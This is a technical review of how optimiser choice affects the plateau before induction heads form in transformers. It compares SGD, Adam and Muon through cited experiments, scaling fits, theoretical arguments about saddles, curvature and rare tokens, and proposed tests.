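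The experiments above support this prediction only loosely. Gopalani and Hu chose a learning rate of 0.1 for SGD because smaller values typically led to much longer plateaus. This effect is in the predicted direction, but they did not report by what factor the plateaus lengthened.

The prediction also fails once the steps are too large for the curvature of the loss. In the single-layer model, the curvature is very low on the plateau, and in simulations by Zucchet and colleagues it is highest during the transition. A learning rate that is stable for thousands of updates can therefore become unstable just as attention starts to rise. Gradient flow cannot describe this instability because it assumes infinitely small steps.

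Adam also breaks the correspondence between the number of updates and gradient-flow time. In the theory, the plateau is long because the gradients are tiny, but Adam divides each gradient by its recent size. On the hardest versions of their single-token task, Zucchet and colleagues found Adam to be up to almost a hundred times faster than SGD. The equations do not include batch size. They use the gradient averaged over all possible data, which has no sampling noise, so they cannot predict whether a larger batch would make an induction head form sooner.

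## Adam, SGD and Muon compared

The closest controlled comparison of SGD and Adam uses a task with a single attention pattern to learn. Zucchet and colleagues trained a transformer with one layer and one head on the same task as their single-layer model, except that the useful vector's position changed from sequence to sequence and an extra input marked it. They varied the vector size $d$ and the context length $T$, counted the updates until the loss had fallen by 80%, and fitted a power law for each optimiser:

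$$n_{\text{SGD}} \approx 6.42\,d^{1.44}\,T^{1.07}, \qquad n_{\text{Adam}} \approx 1.45\,d^{1.31}\,T^{0.57}.$$

Dividing one by the other gives

$$\frac{n_{\text{SGD}}}{n_{\text{Adam}}} \approx 4.4\,d^{0.13}\,T^{0.50}.$$

For $d=T=64$, the fits give a plateau of about 219,000 updates for SGD and 3,600 for Adam, a factor of 61. The gap depends mainly on the context length $T$. Doubling $T$ makes the plateau 2.1 times as long under SGD and 1.5 times as long under Adam, whereas doubling $d$ has a similar effect on both (2.7 and 2.5 times).

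The exponent of $T$ under SGD is close to 1, the value that gradient flow predicts for the single-layer model. The exponents of $d$ are far above the predicted ½ under both optimisers, so the choice of optimiser cannot explain why they differ from the prediction.

Zucchet and colleagues tuned the learning rates by hand and settled on 0.005 for SGD and 0.0001 for Adam, so the factor of 61 is uncertain. If SGD had remained stable at twice its rate, its plateau would have been about half as long. But poor tuning by a constant factor would change only the 4.4 in the ratio. Poor tuning could produce the $T^{0.50}$ only if the best learning rate changed with the context length. This remains possible because they used a single rate for each optimiser.

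The accumulated learning rate can't be used to compare SGD and Adam because its units differ between them. Adam's learning rate is roughly the distance each weight moves per step, while SGD's multiplies the gradient. At $d=T=64$, the accumulated learning rate is about 1,100 for SGD and 0.36 for Adam.

The exponents also depend on the task. When the relevant vector always had the same position, the exponent of $T$ under Adam fell from about 0.57 to 0.3. Depth and width mattered much less. Doubling the number of layers lengthened the plateau by about 4%, and doubling the number of heads by about 12%. Zucchet and colleagues ranked the optimiser as the most important of the three influences.

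This task needs only one of an induction head's two attention patterns. The paper's associative-recall experiments do require an induction head, but they used only Adam. The factor of 61 is therefore evidence about one part of the circuit, and the factor for the whole circuit could be larger or smaller.

### Induction heads trained with SGD

SGD is slower on this task, but it can form induction heads. Two related studies trained simplified attention-only models on pairs of items, with plain SGD and these settings:

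| Study | Model | Learning rate | Batch size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muşat and colleagues | Two layers, all weights trained, 4 to 16 pairs | 1 | 512 |
| Muşat and colleagues | Two layers, followed through training with all weights and with only three numbers | 1 | 256 |
| Muşat and colleagues | Two layers, only three numbers trained, to measure formation times | 100 | 64 |
| Musat and colleagues | Two layers, 4 pairs | 0.1 | 256 |
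| Musat and colleagues | Three layers, 4 pairs, only seven numbers trained | 0.1 | 128 |

The fourth run took 250 updates. At the end, the model correctly answered 77% of the questions solvable only from the context. Musat and colleagues then removed everything except the three directions that make up the induction head, and accuracy was still 75%. When they also removed any one of the three, accuracy was at most 5%. This is good evidence that SGD had built an induction head and that the model was using it.

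SGD multiplies the learning rate by gradients that start out very small for the attention weights, so learning rates of 1 and 100 are less extreme than they look beside the usual values for Adam.

The models make the task easier for SGD by merging the query and key matrices and by either fixing the value matrices or leaving them out. A normal transformer has to learn separate query, key and value matrices, and these additional factors can lengthen the plateau.

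The contexts are also short, with four pairs and a query making nine tokens. If formation time grows with the square of the number of pairs, it would be roughly 16,000 times as long with 512 pairs, or about a thousand tokens, at the same learning rate.

Muşat and colleagues used AdamW for the one standard transformer in their study, which had separate query, key, value and output matrices. They trained it on 8 pairs for 300 updates, with a learning rate of 0.001, a weight decay of 0.01 and a batch size of 512. Their SGD run with 8 pairs lasted 800 updates. Comparing the two runs doesn't isolate the effect of the optimiser, because the architecture, loss function and vector size also differed. The 2026 study also switched to AdamW for its deepest models, which had five layers and had to chain two lookups.

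### Which proofs apply to Adam

Most of the theory of how induction heads form assumes gradient descent, and some of it assumes an artificial version. Muşat and colleagues describe two examples. Nichani and colleagues (2024) prove that a two-layer transformer can learn an induction-like task when it is trained in stages. Bietti and colleagues (2023) show that an induction head can emerge after three gradient steps. Such results show that the gradients point towards the right circuit, but they do not predict how long a plateau lasts in ordinary training, where all the layers change together over thousands of small updates.

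The proof that training stays within 19 dimensions assumes gradient descent with the exact average gradient. The result would also hold for Adam if it used that gradient. In each part of the weight matrices, all the entries that serve the same function receive the same gradient, and the remaining entries receive none. Adam divides each entry's gradient by its recent size, which preserves this pattern.

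With ordinary batches, the remaining entries receive random gradients that average to zero. Adam amplifies this noise along with the signal, so the weights can move further from the 19 dimensions than under SGD.

The timing theorem does not apply to Adam, even with exact gradients, because the formation times it predicts depend on differences in gradient size that Adam largely removes.

### SGD on text

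SGD does much worse on text than on these small tasks. *Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training* (Xu, 2026) compared four optimiser settings on a 51-million-parameter language model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. All runs used the same starting weights, data and warmup of 1,500 updates, with each batch gradient clipped to a maximum norm of 1.

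A tenth of the training sequences were probes. Each contained a codeword paired with a value, and the model had to return the value when given the codeword. The test used distances between the two that had not occurred in training. An induction head could solve this, but Xu reports accuracy on the probe without attention scores, so the results do not show which mechanism the model used.

| Optimiser | Peak learning rate | Weight decay setting | Shrinkage per update at the peak | Validation loss | Best probe accuracy |
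|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.05% | 1.59 | 43% |
| SGD without momentum | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.05% | 8.12 | 0% |
| SGD with momentum | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.5% | 5.10 | 1.5% |
| SGD with Nesterov momentum and separate decay | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.5% | 5.25 | 1.3% |

The last run stopped after 2,000 updates and the others after 4,000. Nesterov momentum is a variant of momentum that computes the gradient one step ahead. Xu attributes the difference to Adam scaling each weight's update separately.

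The published settings suggest a simpler explanation for the two momentum runs, which is that weight decay shrank the network's weights almost to zero. In the third run, the decay was part of the gradient, so momentum of 0.9 made it ten times stronger. The fourth run applied the decay separately, but at a setting ten times higher. At the peak learning rate, both runs shrank the weights by 0.5% per update, ten times as fast as AdamW did. Even with slower decay during warmup, 2,000 updates would reduce the weights to about 0.2% of their starting size unless the gradients offset the decay.

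The measured distances that the weights moved fit this explanation. Between updates 600 and 2,000, decay alone would have moved the weights by about 40% of their original length without momentum and about 55% with it, a ratio of 0.74. Xu measured distances of 40.2 and 54.2, which have the same ratio. Both distances correspond to an original length of about 100, which is the length expected for 25 million weights initialised with GPT-2's usual standard deviation of 0.02. The gradients had apparently contributed almost nothing, and the attention weights in the momentum run had practically disappeared, so no induction head could have formed in that run.

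The problem in the run without momentum was instead that the gradients could move the weights very little. Their length was limited to 1 and the learning rate was at most 0.001, so they could move the weights by no more than about 3 units in the entire run, while a single AdamW update can move them by up to 5. These controls show that SGD fails at the settings tried, but they are weak evidence about SGD with a well-chosen learning rate and weight decay.

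Xu also varied $\beta_2$, which sets how far back Adam averages squared gradients. The best probe accuracy fell from 95% at $\beta_2=0.99$ to 81% at 0.90 and 68% at 0.80. At $\beta_2=0$ it was 0.5%, and the weights moved more than a thousand times as far as in the other runs. With that setting, Adam divides its averaged gradient by the size of the current gradient alone, so a weight whose current gradient is near zero takes a huge step.

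The smaller differences are less certain, because AdamW with $\beta_2=0.95$ reached 94% in this experiment but 43% in the comparison with SGD, although both experiments reportedly used the same optimiser settings and training length.

Seo, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a better test of SGD on text in *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures*, varying the learning rate widely. Their models combine attention with Mamba layers, which carry information forward in a running state. They trained these models on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, for 20,000 updates, each on 64 sequences of 128 tokens. The learning rates they list are base values. For the hidden layers, they divide these by the model's width.

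| Model and width | AdamW: best rate | AdamW: loss | SGD: best rate up to 100 | SGD: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating Mamba and combined layers, 256 | 1 | 3.52 | 100 | 5.12 |
| Alternating Mamba and combined layers, 1,024 | 1 | 3.13 | 100 | 5.18 |
| Combined layers only, 256 | 1 | 3.49 | 100 | 5.12 |
| Combined layers only, 1,024 | 1 | 3.08 | 100 | 5.17 |

So SGD needed a learning rate at least 100 times Adam's. For the models with only combined layers, Seo and colleagues extended the search and found that the best rates were 1,000 for the narrow model and 3,000 for the wide one. The losses improved only to 5.07 and 5.00, and each model diverged at the next higher rate. A poorly chosen learning rate therefore explains little of SGD's disadvantage here.

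Shorter runs of 2,000 updates tested Adam's two main components separately. Removing momentum from Adam raised the loss by 2 to 9%, while SGD with momentum did far worse than Adam without momentum. However, the learning-rate search for these runs stopped at 1, so SGD never ran at a suitable rate.

The models trained with SGD were stuck at a loss of about 5 in both studies and may well lack induction heads, but establishing this would require a prefix-matching score. The loss curves alone can't show that these models were on the plateau before induction heads form, because the studies used different datasets and their losses aren't directly comparable. Mamba layers further complicate the comparison because they can carry information from earlier tokens without attention.

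### Muon

Muon is a newer optimiser that has spread quickly because it trains some models faster than Adam. DeepSeek used it for its V4 model. Adam rescales each weight separately, while Muon rescales the update to a whole weight matrix. It first keeps a running sum of gradients, as SGD with momentum does. Any matrix $G$ can be written as

$$G = U S V^{\top},$$

where the columns of $U$ and $V$ are perpendicular directions and the diagonal matrix $S$ holds the singular values, which measure how strongly $G$ acts along each direction. Muon replaces all the non-zero singular values with 1:

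$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\, U V^{\top}.$$

Muon orthogonalises its updates. It approximates this with a short sequence of matrix multiplications because the exact decomposition would be too slow. If a gradient is 100 times stronger in one direction than in another, SGD moves 100 times further in the first direction, while Muon moves equally far in both. Making the whole gradient five times smaller leaves Muon's update unchanged.

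A matrix that stores associations shows what this changes. Suppose that $W$ has to map inputs $x_i$ to outputs $y_i$, that the inputs are perpendicular to each other and have length 1, that the same holds for the outputs, and that pair $i$ makes up a fraction $p_i$ of the data. Let $c_i$ be the strength with which $W$ has stored the pair, with a target of 1. For the squared error, the gradient has the singular values $p_i(1-c_i)$, so gradient flow gives

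$$\frac{dc_i}{dt} = p_i\,(1-c_i).$$

A pair is half learned after $\ln 2/p_i$ units of time, which is about 7 for a pair that makes up a tenth of the data and about 690 for one that makes up a thousandth. With exact orthogonalisation, $dc_i/dt=1$ until the pair is learned, so both pairs are half learned after 0.5 units. Real batches weaken this equalising effect, because a batch without a rare pair provides no gradient for it.

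Adam would also equalise the pairs if each pair had its own weight. But tokens in a language model share weights, so Adam's rescaling of individual weights does not separate one pair from another.

An induction head has to match and copy both common and rare tokens, so Muon might develop these abilities more evenly across the vocabulary. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) reviews related results in which Muon learned features of very unequal frequency much faster than gradient descent. The paper's own theory covers Muon without momentum and with exact orthogonalisation.

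For a network of two linear layers with small starting weights, gradient descent learns one direction at a time and has to escape a saddle point before learning each one. A direction with target strength $s$ takes time proportional to $1/s$. Simplified Muon learns all the directions at once, without passing these saddle points. Each layer grows at a constant speed, so their product grows as $t^2$. A direction therefore reaches its target strength $s$ after a time proportional to $\sqrt s$, and the weakest directions finish first.

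Dragutinović and colleagues extended the analysis to attention without the softmax. The model is given examples of a linear function in its context and has to apply the function to a new input. Each head's contribution is the product of three weights: value, key and query. Gradient flow learns one head at a time, with a plateau before each. Simplified Muon learns all the heads together, and the head responsible for a direction in which the inputs have variance $\lambda$ finishes after a time proportional to $\lambda^{-1/3}$. This is because, with a long context, the product has to reach $1/\lambda$, and it grows as $t^3$ when its three factors grow at constant speed.

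If the variance is eight times smaller, simplified Muon takes twice as long. Under gradient flow, a head starting from the same small weights would take about 64 times as long, because its initial speed is proportional to $\lambda^2$.

This suggests that Muon could shorten the plateau before an induction head forms, since that plateau also occurs because each factor's gradient is tiny while the other factors are small. The proof does not cover this case. It assumes a single layer without softmax, starting weights already aligned with the data, and as many heads as input dimensions.

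Muon could also complicate the measurements by spreading computation across heads. Dragutinović and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with two softmax heads per layer to continue sequences that move around a circle of eight numbers in fixed steps. Training included steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, and the test used a step of −2. After training with SGD, the model mostly used one head and handled −2 nearly as well as 2. After training with Muon, it used both heads more equally and did poorly on −2.

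An induction head would have solved the test almost completely. With steps of −2, the sequence repeats every four numbers, so from the sixth number on, copying whatever followed the previous occurrence is always correct. The Muon model had apparently learned rules for particular steps instead. This is one small task with a loss based on squared error, and the paper reports losses and final weights here, not when a particular head formed. Still, the result points to a problem with scoring a model by its best head. If Muon spreads the same function over several heads, the best single score may rise later or level off lower than expected from the model's overall ability.

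Comparisons with Muon also need a learning rate tuned for each model width. Seo and colleagues used Muon for the hidden weight matrices and AdamW for everything else. Muon's best learning rate was 0.01 at widths of 256 and 512 but 0.005 at 1,024. Keeping the narrowest model's rate raised the widest model's loss by 3.6% in one architecture and 7.8% in the other. AdamW's best rate stayed the same across widths in their main experiments. If a study uses one Muon learning rate for all widths, a delay in induction head formation in the wider models could come from the poorly chosen rate rather than from orthogonalisation.

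## Why Adam leaves the plateau sooner

Researchers have proposed several reasons why Adam trains transformers faster than SGD, and four of them could apply to the plateau before an induction head forms. Adam keeps moving the weights where gradients are tiny. It adapts to curvature that differs between weight matrices. It learns rare tokens faster than SGD does, and it sustains a much higher effective learning rate. These explanations overlap, and most of the experiments supporting them measured the loss of a whole model rather than the formation of induction heads.

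### Step size near the saddle

Let $x$ be the distance a model has moved from a saddle along the direction in which the loss curves downwards. If the loss is $-\tfrac12\lambda x^2$, the gradient has size $\lambda x$. Gradient descent multiplies $x$ by $1+\eta\lambda$ at each update, so the number of updates needed is

$$n_{\text{GD}} \approx \frac{\ln(x_{\text{end}}/x_{\text{start}})}{\eta\lambda}.$$

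Sign descent, a simplified form of Adam, uses only the sign of each gradient and moves every weight by exactly $\eta$:

$$n_{\text{sign}} = \frac{x_{\text{end}}-x_{\text{start}}}{\eta} \approx \frac{x_{\text{end}}}{\eta}.$$

With sign descent, the curvature $\lambda$ no longer affects how fast $x$ grows. For example, $\lambda = 1/4{,}096$ in the single-layer model with a context of 512 and a dimension of 64. At that value, gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 needs about 18,900 updates to increase $x$ from 0.01 to 1, while sign descent with a learning rate of 0.001 needs 990.

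These numbers depend on the learning rates. At a rate of 19, gradient descent would be as fast as Adam, so the argument works only if something, such as steep curvature elsewhere in the network, prevents SGD from using a rate that high.

Batch noise also weakens Adam's advantage. Suppose that a weight's gradient averages $g$ and varies between batches with standard deviation $\nu$. Adam divides by roughly $\sqrt{g^2+\nu^2}$, so its average step is about

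$$\eta\,\frac{g}{\sqrt{g^2+\nu^2}}.$$

This is close to $\eta$ when the noise is weak. When the noise dominates, it is close to $\eta g/\nu$, which is proportional to the gradient again, as in SGD. The illustration then gives these times:

| Method | Learning rate | Updates, context of 512 | Updates, context of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 1 | 18,900 | 37,700 |
| Sign descent | 0.001 | 990 | 990 |
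| Adam, $\nu = 1/4{,}096$ | 0.001 | 4,800 | 9,300 |
| Adam, $\nu = 10/4{,}096$ | 0.001 | 46,100 | 92,100 |

With strong noise, the time Adam takes to leave the plateau depends on the context length almost as much as gradient descent's does. Quadrupling the batch size then halves Adam's time, because $\nu$ falls as $1/\sqrt B$, but leaves SGD's average step unchanged. The calculation covers only average movement, and random steps could also carry the weights away from the saddle.

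The measured plateaus fit this explanation fairly well. In the single-layer model, exact sign descent raises the useful position's score by $\eta$ per update and lowers the others by $\eta$, so attention on the useful token reaches ½ after about $\ln T/(2\eta)$ updates. Between contexts of 64 and 512, this number grows roughly as $T^{0.2}$. Under Adam, Zucchet and colleagues measured exponents of 0.3 for a fixed position and 0.57 for a varying one, both between 0.2 and the exponent of about 1 under SGD. Batch noise could explain why the measured exponents exceed 0.2.

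The noise-free argument overestimates how much Adam helps an induction head form. If sign descent trains the three parameters that control the head, all three grow at the same speed after the first few updates, and attention becomes strong once the scores reach about $\ln 2N$ for $N$ pairs. Going from 100 to 200 pairs would then lengthen training by 13%, whereas gradient flow predicts that training would take four times as long. When Zucchet and colleagues trained an ordinary transformer with Adam on a similar task, doubling the number of pairs made training take almost five times as long. Noise and the smaller learning rates used for harder tasks may both have contributed, but Adam does not remove the effect of small gradients on this task.

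Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Optimization and Generalization of Two-Layer Transformers with Sign Gradient Descent*, analysed sign descent in a model with separate query and key weights. The model has one attention layer followed by a fixed linear layer. Each input has two tokens, one carrying the label and the other containing much stronger random noise. In their simulation, training went through four stages:

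1. During the first 2 updates, the value weights start responding to the noise.
2. Up to update 10, the query and key weights' responses to the noise take on matching signs. The share that match rises from 52% to 98%.
3. Up to update 40, the query and key weights' responses to the label token take their signs from the combined responses to the noise in all training examples.
4. Up to update 2,000, attention moves away from an even split, and the remaining signs align.

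Attention stays close to an even split during the first three stages because the query and key weights are still small. Both grow linearly, so their product, the attention score, grows with the square of time.

This result suggests that we could tell the optimisers apart by varying $\sigma$, the size of the starting query and key weights. A smaller $\sigma$ prolongs the plateau under gradient flow, but under sign descent it shortens the time the signs take to align, which is proportional to $\sigma/\eta$.

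Sign descent also amplifies gradients that don't help on new data. In the proof, the training loss falls exponentially, but the model attends to the noise and its test loss stays high. In the experiments, Adam behaved similarly and generalised worse than gradient descent on noisy images of digits. Memorising noise should be harder in language-model training, where the model sees most text only once. The analysis doesn't directly cover induction heads, because the model it studies has one attention layer and two tokens of context.

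### Curvature that differs between weight matrices

SGD applies one learning rate to the whole network. If the loss curves much more sharply for some weight matrices than for others, the sharpest ones limit the learning rate and the flatter ones learn slowly. Adam can take different-sized steps in each matrix.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Why Transformers Need Adam*, looked for this problem in the Hessian. They estimated its eigenvalues for transformers and for convolutional networks, an older type of image model on which SGD matches Adam. The eigenvalues of the full Hessian looked similar in both. The researchers then examined one weight matrix at a time, using only the second derivatives with respect to that matrix's weights. The eigenvalue distributions were similar across the matrices of a convolutional network but very different across those of a transformer.

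To put a number on this, they calculated a statistical distance between the distributions for every pair of matrices, before training unless stated otherwise:

| Model | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Two convolutional networks | about 0.1 |
| GPT-2, already pretrained | 18.8 |
| MLP-Mixer, an image model without attention | 34.9 |
| BERT, a language model | 53.4 |
| GPT-2 | 83.2 |
| ViT-base, an image transformer | 286.4 |

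SGD's disadvantage tended to grow with this distance. It also grew when rescaling the layers of a small attention-free network made their curvatures more different. On the pretrained GPT-2, SGD was slower than Adam but reached a similar loss.

The clearest test used two quadratic functions with the same nine eigenvalues, divided differently among three blocks of weights:

| Arrangement | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Result |
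|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped | 1, 2, 3 | 99, 100, 101 | 4,998, 4,999, 5,000 | Gradient descent far behind Adam |
| Mixed | 1, 99, 4,998 | 2, 100, 4,999 | 3, 101, 5,000 | Gradient descent level with Adam |

Since the eigenvalues are identical, their arrangement must account for the difference. The accompanying theorem is less persuasive. It bounds the time of gradient descent by $\kappa$, the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue, and that of a simplified Adam by $r\max_l\kappa_l$, where $\kappa_l$ is the same ratio within block $l$ and $r$ depends on the starting point.

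For the grouped example, Zhang, Chen and colleagues take $\max_l\kappa_l\approx1$ and $r\le1{,}000$, which held for at least two-thirds of random starts, and conclude that Adam could be five times faster. But the first block's ratio is 3, so the bound supports a factor of only 1.7. *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* (2026) repeats the factor of five. It also acknowledges that nobody had checked whether the Hessians of convolutional networks are nearly block-diagonal, meaning that the second derivatives linking different blocks are small.

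The argument is difficult to apply to the plateau. These quadratics have only positive eigenvalues, so they contain no saddle to escape. Examining each matrix separately also ignores the second derivatives that link matrices, which make escape possible. In the single-layer model, the negative eigenvalue comes entirely from the mixed derivative between the weight and the attention score. An induction head likewise depends on interactions between matrices, including matrices in different layers.

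Differences in curvature could matter more once the head has begun to form. Zucchet and colleagues calculated that when attention on the useful token has reached $1-\varepsilon$, the curvature is about $1/d$ for the weight and $\varepsilon$ for the attention score. With $d=64$ and 99.9% attention, these are about 0.016 and 0.001. A learning rate suited to the weight would therefore sharpen the attention slowly, which would have more effect on how the score levels off than on when it starts to rise.

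*Closing the Curvature Gap* (Petrov, Kiselev and colleagues, 2025) derives the exact Hessian of a transformer block, including its normalisation and feed-forward layers. In a one-block transformer that classified images of digits, the value weights had the largest second derivatives before and after training. If the same holds while an induction head forms, the value weights would limit the learning rate SGD can use, so the query and key weights would learn slowly.

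This experiment neither confirms nor contradicts the paper's upper bounds on curvature, although the paper presents it as confirmation of its theory. The bounds grow with the sixth power of the input size for query and key weights and the fourth power for value weights, but upper bounds do not establish which curvature is larger in a particular model.

*Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap* (Zhang, Islamov and colleagues, 2026) reports a counterexample to the general claim. An image transformer trained on ImageNet-21K, a large collection of labelled photographs, reached a 12% lower training loss with SGD than with Adam. Image transformers had the most uneven curvature of all the models in the 2024 study. The newer model differs in size and design, and its curvature might be more even, but a transformer's varied components are clearly not enough to make SGD do worse than Adam.

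### Rare tokens

A few tokens make up much of any text, and a very large number of rare ones make up the rest. In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) trained a small GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. They divided the tokens the model had to predict into ten groups by frequency, each covering about a tenth of the data. Adam reduced the loss in every group, but SGD made little or no progress on the rarest tokens.

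In a simple model of why this happens, each token $k$ has frequency $\pi_k$ and its own weight, with a quadratic loss. The token's contribution to the gradient is proportional to $\pi_k$, so gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies its error by $1-\eta\pi_k$ at each update. If frequency is proportional to $1/k$ and $\eta = 1/\pi_1$, the most common token is learned in one update, while the thousandth most common takes about 690 updates to halve its error. A much higher learning rate would make the most common token's weight unstable. Sign descent moves both weights at the same speed because $\pi_k$ does not affect the sign of the gradient.

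Kunstner and colleagues proved that, for a linear classifier with one distinct input per class, the loss on a class $k$ with frequency $\pi_k$ falls as $1/(\pi_k t)$ under gradient flow. Under sign descent it falls exponentially, at a rate that does not depend on $\pi_k$.

They also produced the effect in image models by adding about 10,000 rare classes, with five examples each, to a dataset of handwritten digits. Half the images then belonged to rare classes. Gradient descent made almost no progress on that half, while Adam learned both halves. The same problem appeared when each update used the whole dataset, so batch noise was not the cause. Giving rare classes more weight in the loss improved SGD's results.

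In a language model, much of this problem should arise in the output layer, where each token has its own row of weights. Zhang, Islamov and colleagues tested which parts need Adam by training a 50-million-parameter language model with Adam on some layers and SGD on the rest:

| Layers trained with Adam | Training loss | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.995 | 0% |
| Normalisation | 3.962 | 11% |
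| Input embedding | 3.891 | 33% |
| Output layer | 3.780 | 69% |
| All three | 3.719 | 88% |
| Every layer | 3.683 | 100% |

SGD could train all the attention and feed-forward matrices, with Adam training only those three parts, and the final loss was still within 1% of the loss under Adam alone. This is strong evidence that most of the difference in final loss between SGD and Adam arises outside the attention layers. It doesn't show that an induction head would form as early as it does under Adam alone, because a model that forms one late can still catch up in loss by the end of training.

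SGD can do worse than Adam even without uneven frequencies. In the same study, SGD's final loss was about 11% higher for a model trained on human DNA with a vocabulary of five symbols, four of them almost equally common. On a dataset of images with uneven class frequencies, a newer transformer design and gradient clipping, which shrinks any gradient that exceeds a set size, reduced the gap between the two optimisers by 93%. Rare classes can slow SGD down, but how much depends on the architecture and the training method.

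This explanation applies to induction heads trained on text, not to the synthetic task used to compare SGD and Adam. In that task the inputs are random vectors and the target is another vector, so there are no rare classes, but Adam was still much faster.

On text, an induction head has to match and copy rare tokens as well as common ones. Under SGD, it would probably work on common tokens long before rare ones. A single prefix-matching score could hide this if the test sequences draw tokens evenly from the vocabulary. Most of those tokens will be rare in ordinary text, so the head may seem absent even though it already works on common ones.

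Memorisation could add to the delay. In Musat and colleagues' model, learning fixed associations between common tokens weakens the induction head's gradient. Adam would largely cancel that reduction because it divides each update by the recent size of the gradient, provided that batch noise does not dominate the gradient.

### The largest learning rate SGD can use

Glentis, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training*, compared the learning rates that the two optimisers actually apply. Adam's effective learning rate for a weight is the factor by which it multiplies the averaged gradient:

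$$\frac{\eta}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}.$$

In a language model with 130 million parameters, this factor averaged between about 100 and 10,000 for most of training, although Adam's nominal learning rate was 0.003. SGD's best rate was 0.5, and higher values made training diverge. Momentum in this experiment averaged gradients instead of summing them, so 0.5 corresponds to 0.05 in the SGD formula used earlier. By the end of training, SGD's weights had moved about 340 units from their starting point and Adam's had moved about 13,000.

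Two irregularities kept SGD's learning rate low. The gradients of individual layers sometimes spiked, especially early in training, and the output layer's gradients were much larger for common tokens than for rare ones. Glentis and colleagues therefore added two limits to SGD:

- **Layer limit.** If the root-mean-square size of a layer's update exceeds 0.0005, they scale the whole update down to that size.
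- **Token limit.** In the output layer, they cap the length of each token's averaged gradient at 0.001 before multiplying by the learning rate.

For a layer with averaged gradient $m$, the first limit is

$$\Delta\theta = -\min\left(1,\frac{c}{\lVert\eta m\rVert_{\text{RMS}}}\right)\eta m,$$

with $c=0.0005$. Most gradients stay below both limits and keep their relative sizes, unlike under Adam. With both limits, SGD could use a learning rate of 100 in the smallest model. With either one alone, rates above 1 still caused spikes and divergence.

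| Model size | Adam: loss | Plain SGD: loss | SGD with both limits: loss | Learning rate with both limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | 3.11 | 5.07 | 3.24 | 100 |
| 350 million | 2.78 | 4.14 | 2.87 | 200 |
| 1 billion | 2.51 | 3.95 | 2.60 | 300 |

The limits closed about 93% of the gap at every model size. For the largest model, the layer limit was 0.0002. With the limits, the smallest model's loss ranged only from 3.24 to 3.26 across four random seeds, so chance cannot explain the improvement.

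A single learning rate for the whole network recovered most of Adam's performance, so differences between weight matrices can explain less of Adam's advantage. The results fit the rare-token explanation better. Large gradients for common tokens had kept the learning rate low for everything else, and the token limit removed that constraint.

A higher learning rate should also shorten the plateau. The smallest model's runs had 5,000 updates, with warmup and cosine decay, so its accumulated learning rate was about 1,250 for plain SGD and 250,000 for SGD with the limits. If a head needed about 5,100 units of gradient-flow time, as in the single-layer model with a context of 512, plain SGD would still be on the plateau when training ended. SGD with the limits would leave the plateau after about 230 updates, during warmup, if the limits did not shrink its steps.

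This explanation starts from the same small gradients as the saddle argument but adds a reason why SGD can't just use a higher learning rate. Glentis and colleagues measured the loss and the movement of the weights, not attention patterns, so we don't know how the limits affect induction heads.

### When SGD beats Adam

Adam's advantage over SGD can also depend on batch size. Zhang, Islamov and colleagues trained transformers and other networks on text, images, DNA and molecules. They kept the number of training examples fixed and tuned both optimisers' learning rate and momentum at each batch size. SGD tended to do better with small batches and Adam with large ones, but the crossover point varied widely. On DNA, Adam was ahead even with one sequence per batch. With ResNet50, a convolutional network, on ImageNet-21K, SGD was still ahead with 65,536 images per batch.

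The noisy step formula suggests one reason, which is that while noise dominates, a larger batch increases Adam's average step in proportion to $\sqrt B$ but leaves SGD's unchanged. The paper cites the same $\sqrt B$ speedup for sign descent early in training. If this speedup applies on the plateau, quadrupling the batch should double Adam's lead over SGD in forming an induction head, as long as noise still dominates.

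The paper also offers a theory of the crossover, which replaces Adam with sign descent, and clipped SGD with SGD that normalises the gradient. It compares the loss's smoothness constants under two measures of distance. Their ratio $r$ lies between 1 and the number of weights $d$. If $r$ is below $d^{1/3}$, which is 1,000 for a billion weights, sign descent is better either at every batch size or above some batch size. If $r$ is higher, normalised SGD is better at every batch size.

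This theory bounds how quickly the gradient becomes small. On the plateau the gradient is already small even though the model hasn't learned the task, so the bounds can't predict when an induction head will form.

### Which explanations have been tested on head formation

None of these studies compared the explanations by measuring when an induction head formed. The closest evidence comes from the synthetic task with one attention pattern:

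| Explanation | Evidence on attention | Evidence on overall loss |
|---|---|---|
| Small gradients near the saddle | Adam's plateau is shorter and depends less on context length (Zucchet and colleagues); attention analysed under sign descent with two tokens (Li and colleagues) | The same experiments also recorded the loss |
| Curvature differs between matrices | No test of formation time | Language and image models, quadratic functions |
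| Rare tokens | No test; the synthetic task shows a gap without them | Language models and image models with uneven classes |
| Effective learning rate | No test | Language models of up to 1 billion parameters |

The saddle argument has the best support, because it predicts both the direction of the effect and roughly how it changes with context length. But the synthetic comparison did not isolate the cause, because its model also has weight matrices with different curvatures and SGD's learning rate was also limited.

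Overall loss is a poor substitute for formation time because the gap in loss between Adam and SGD can develop after the plateau. Zhang, Islamov and colleagues trained a language model with Adam, saved it at several points, and continued training from each with either Adam or SGD. On a single pass through web text, the runs that switched to SGD ended with a higher loss than those that stayed with Adam. If induction heads had already formed by the time of the switch, both runs started with them, so a difference in formation time cannot explain the gap.

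Separate experiments could test each explanation using prefix-matching scores saved throughout training. Raising SGD's learning rate only for the query and key weights would test the role of curvature differences. Scoring common and rare tokens separately would test the rare-token explanation. Adding the two limits to SGD at its usual learning rate, and then raising the rate, would show whether the higher rate itself makes the induction head form earlier. The most direct test of the saddle argument is to make the starting query and key weights smaller, which should delay the head under SGD but have little effect, or even make it form earlier, under Adam with large batches.

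## How curvature limits the learning rate while the head forms

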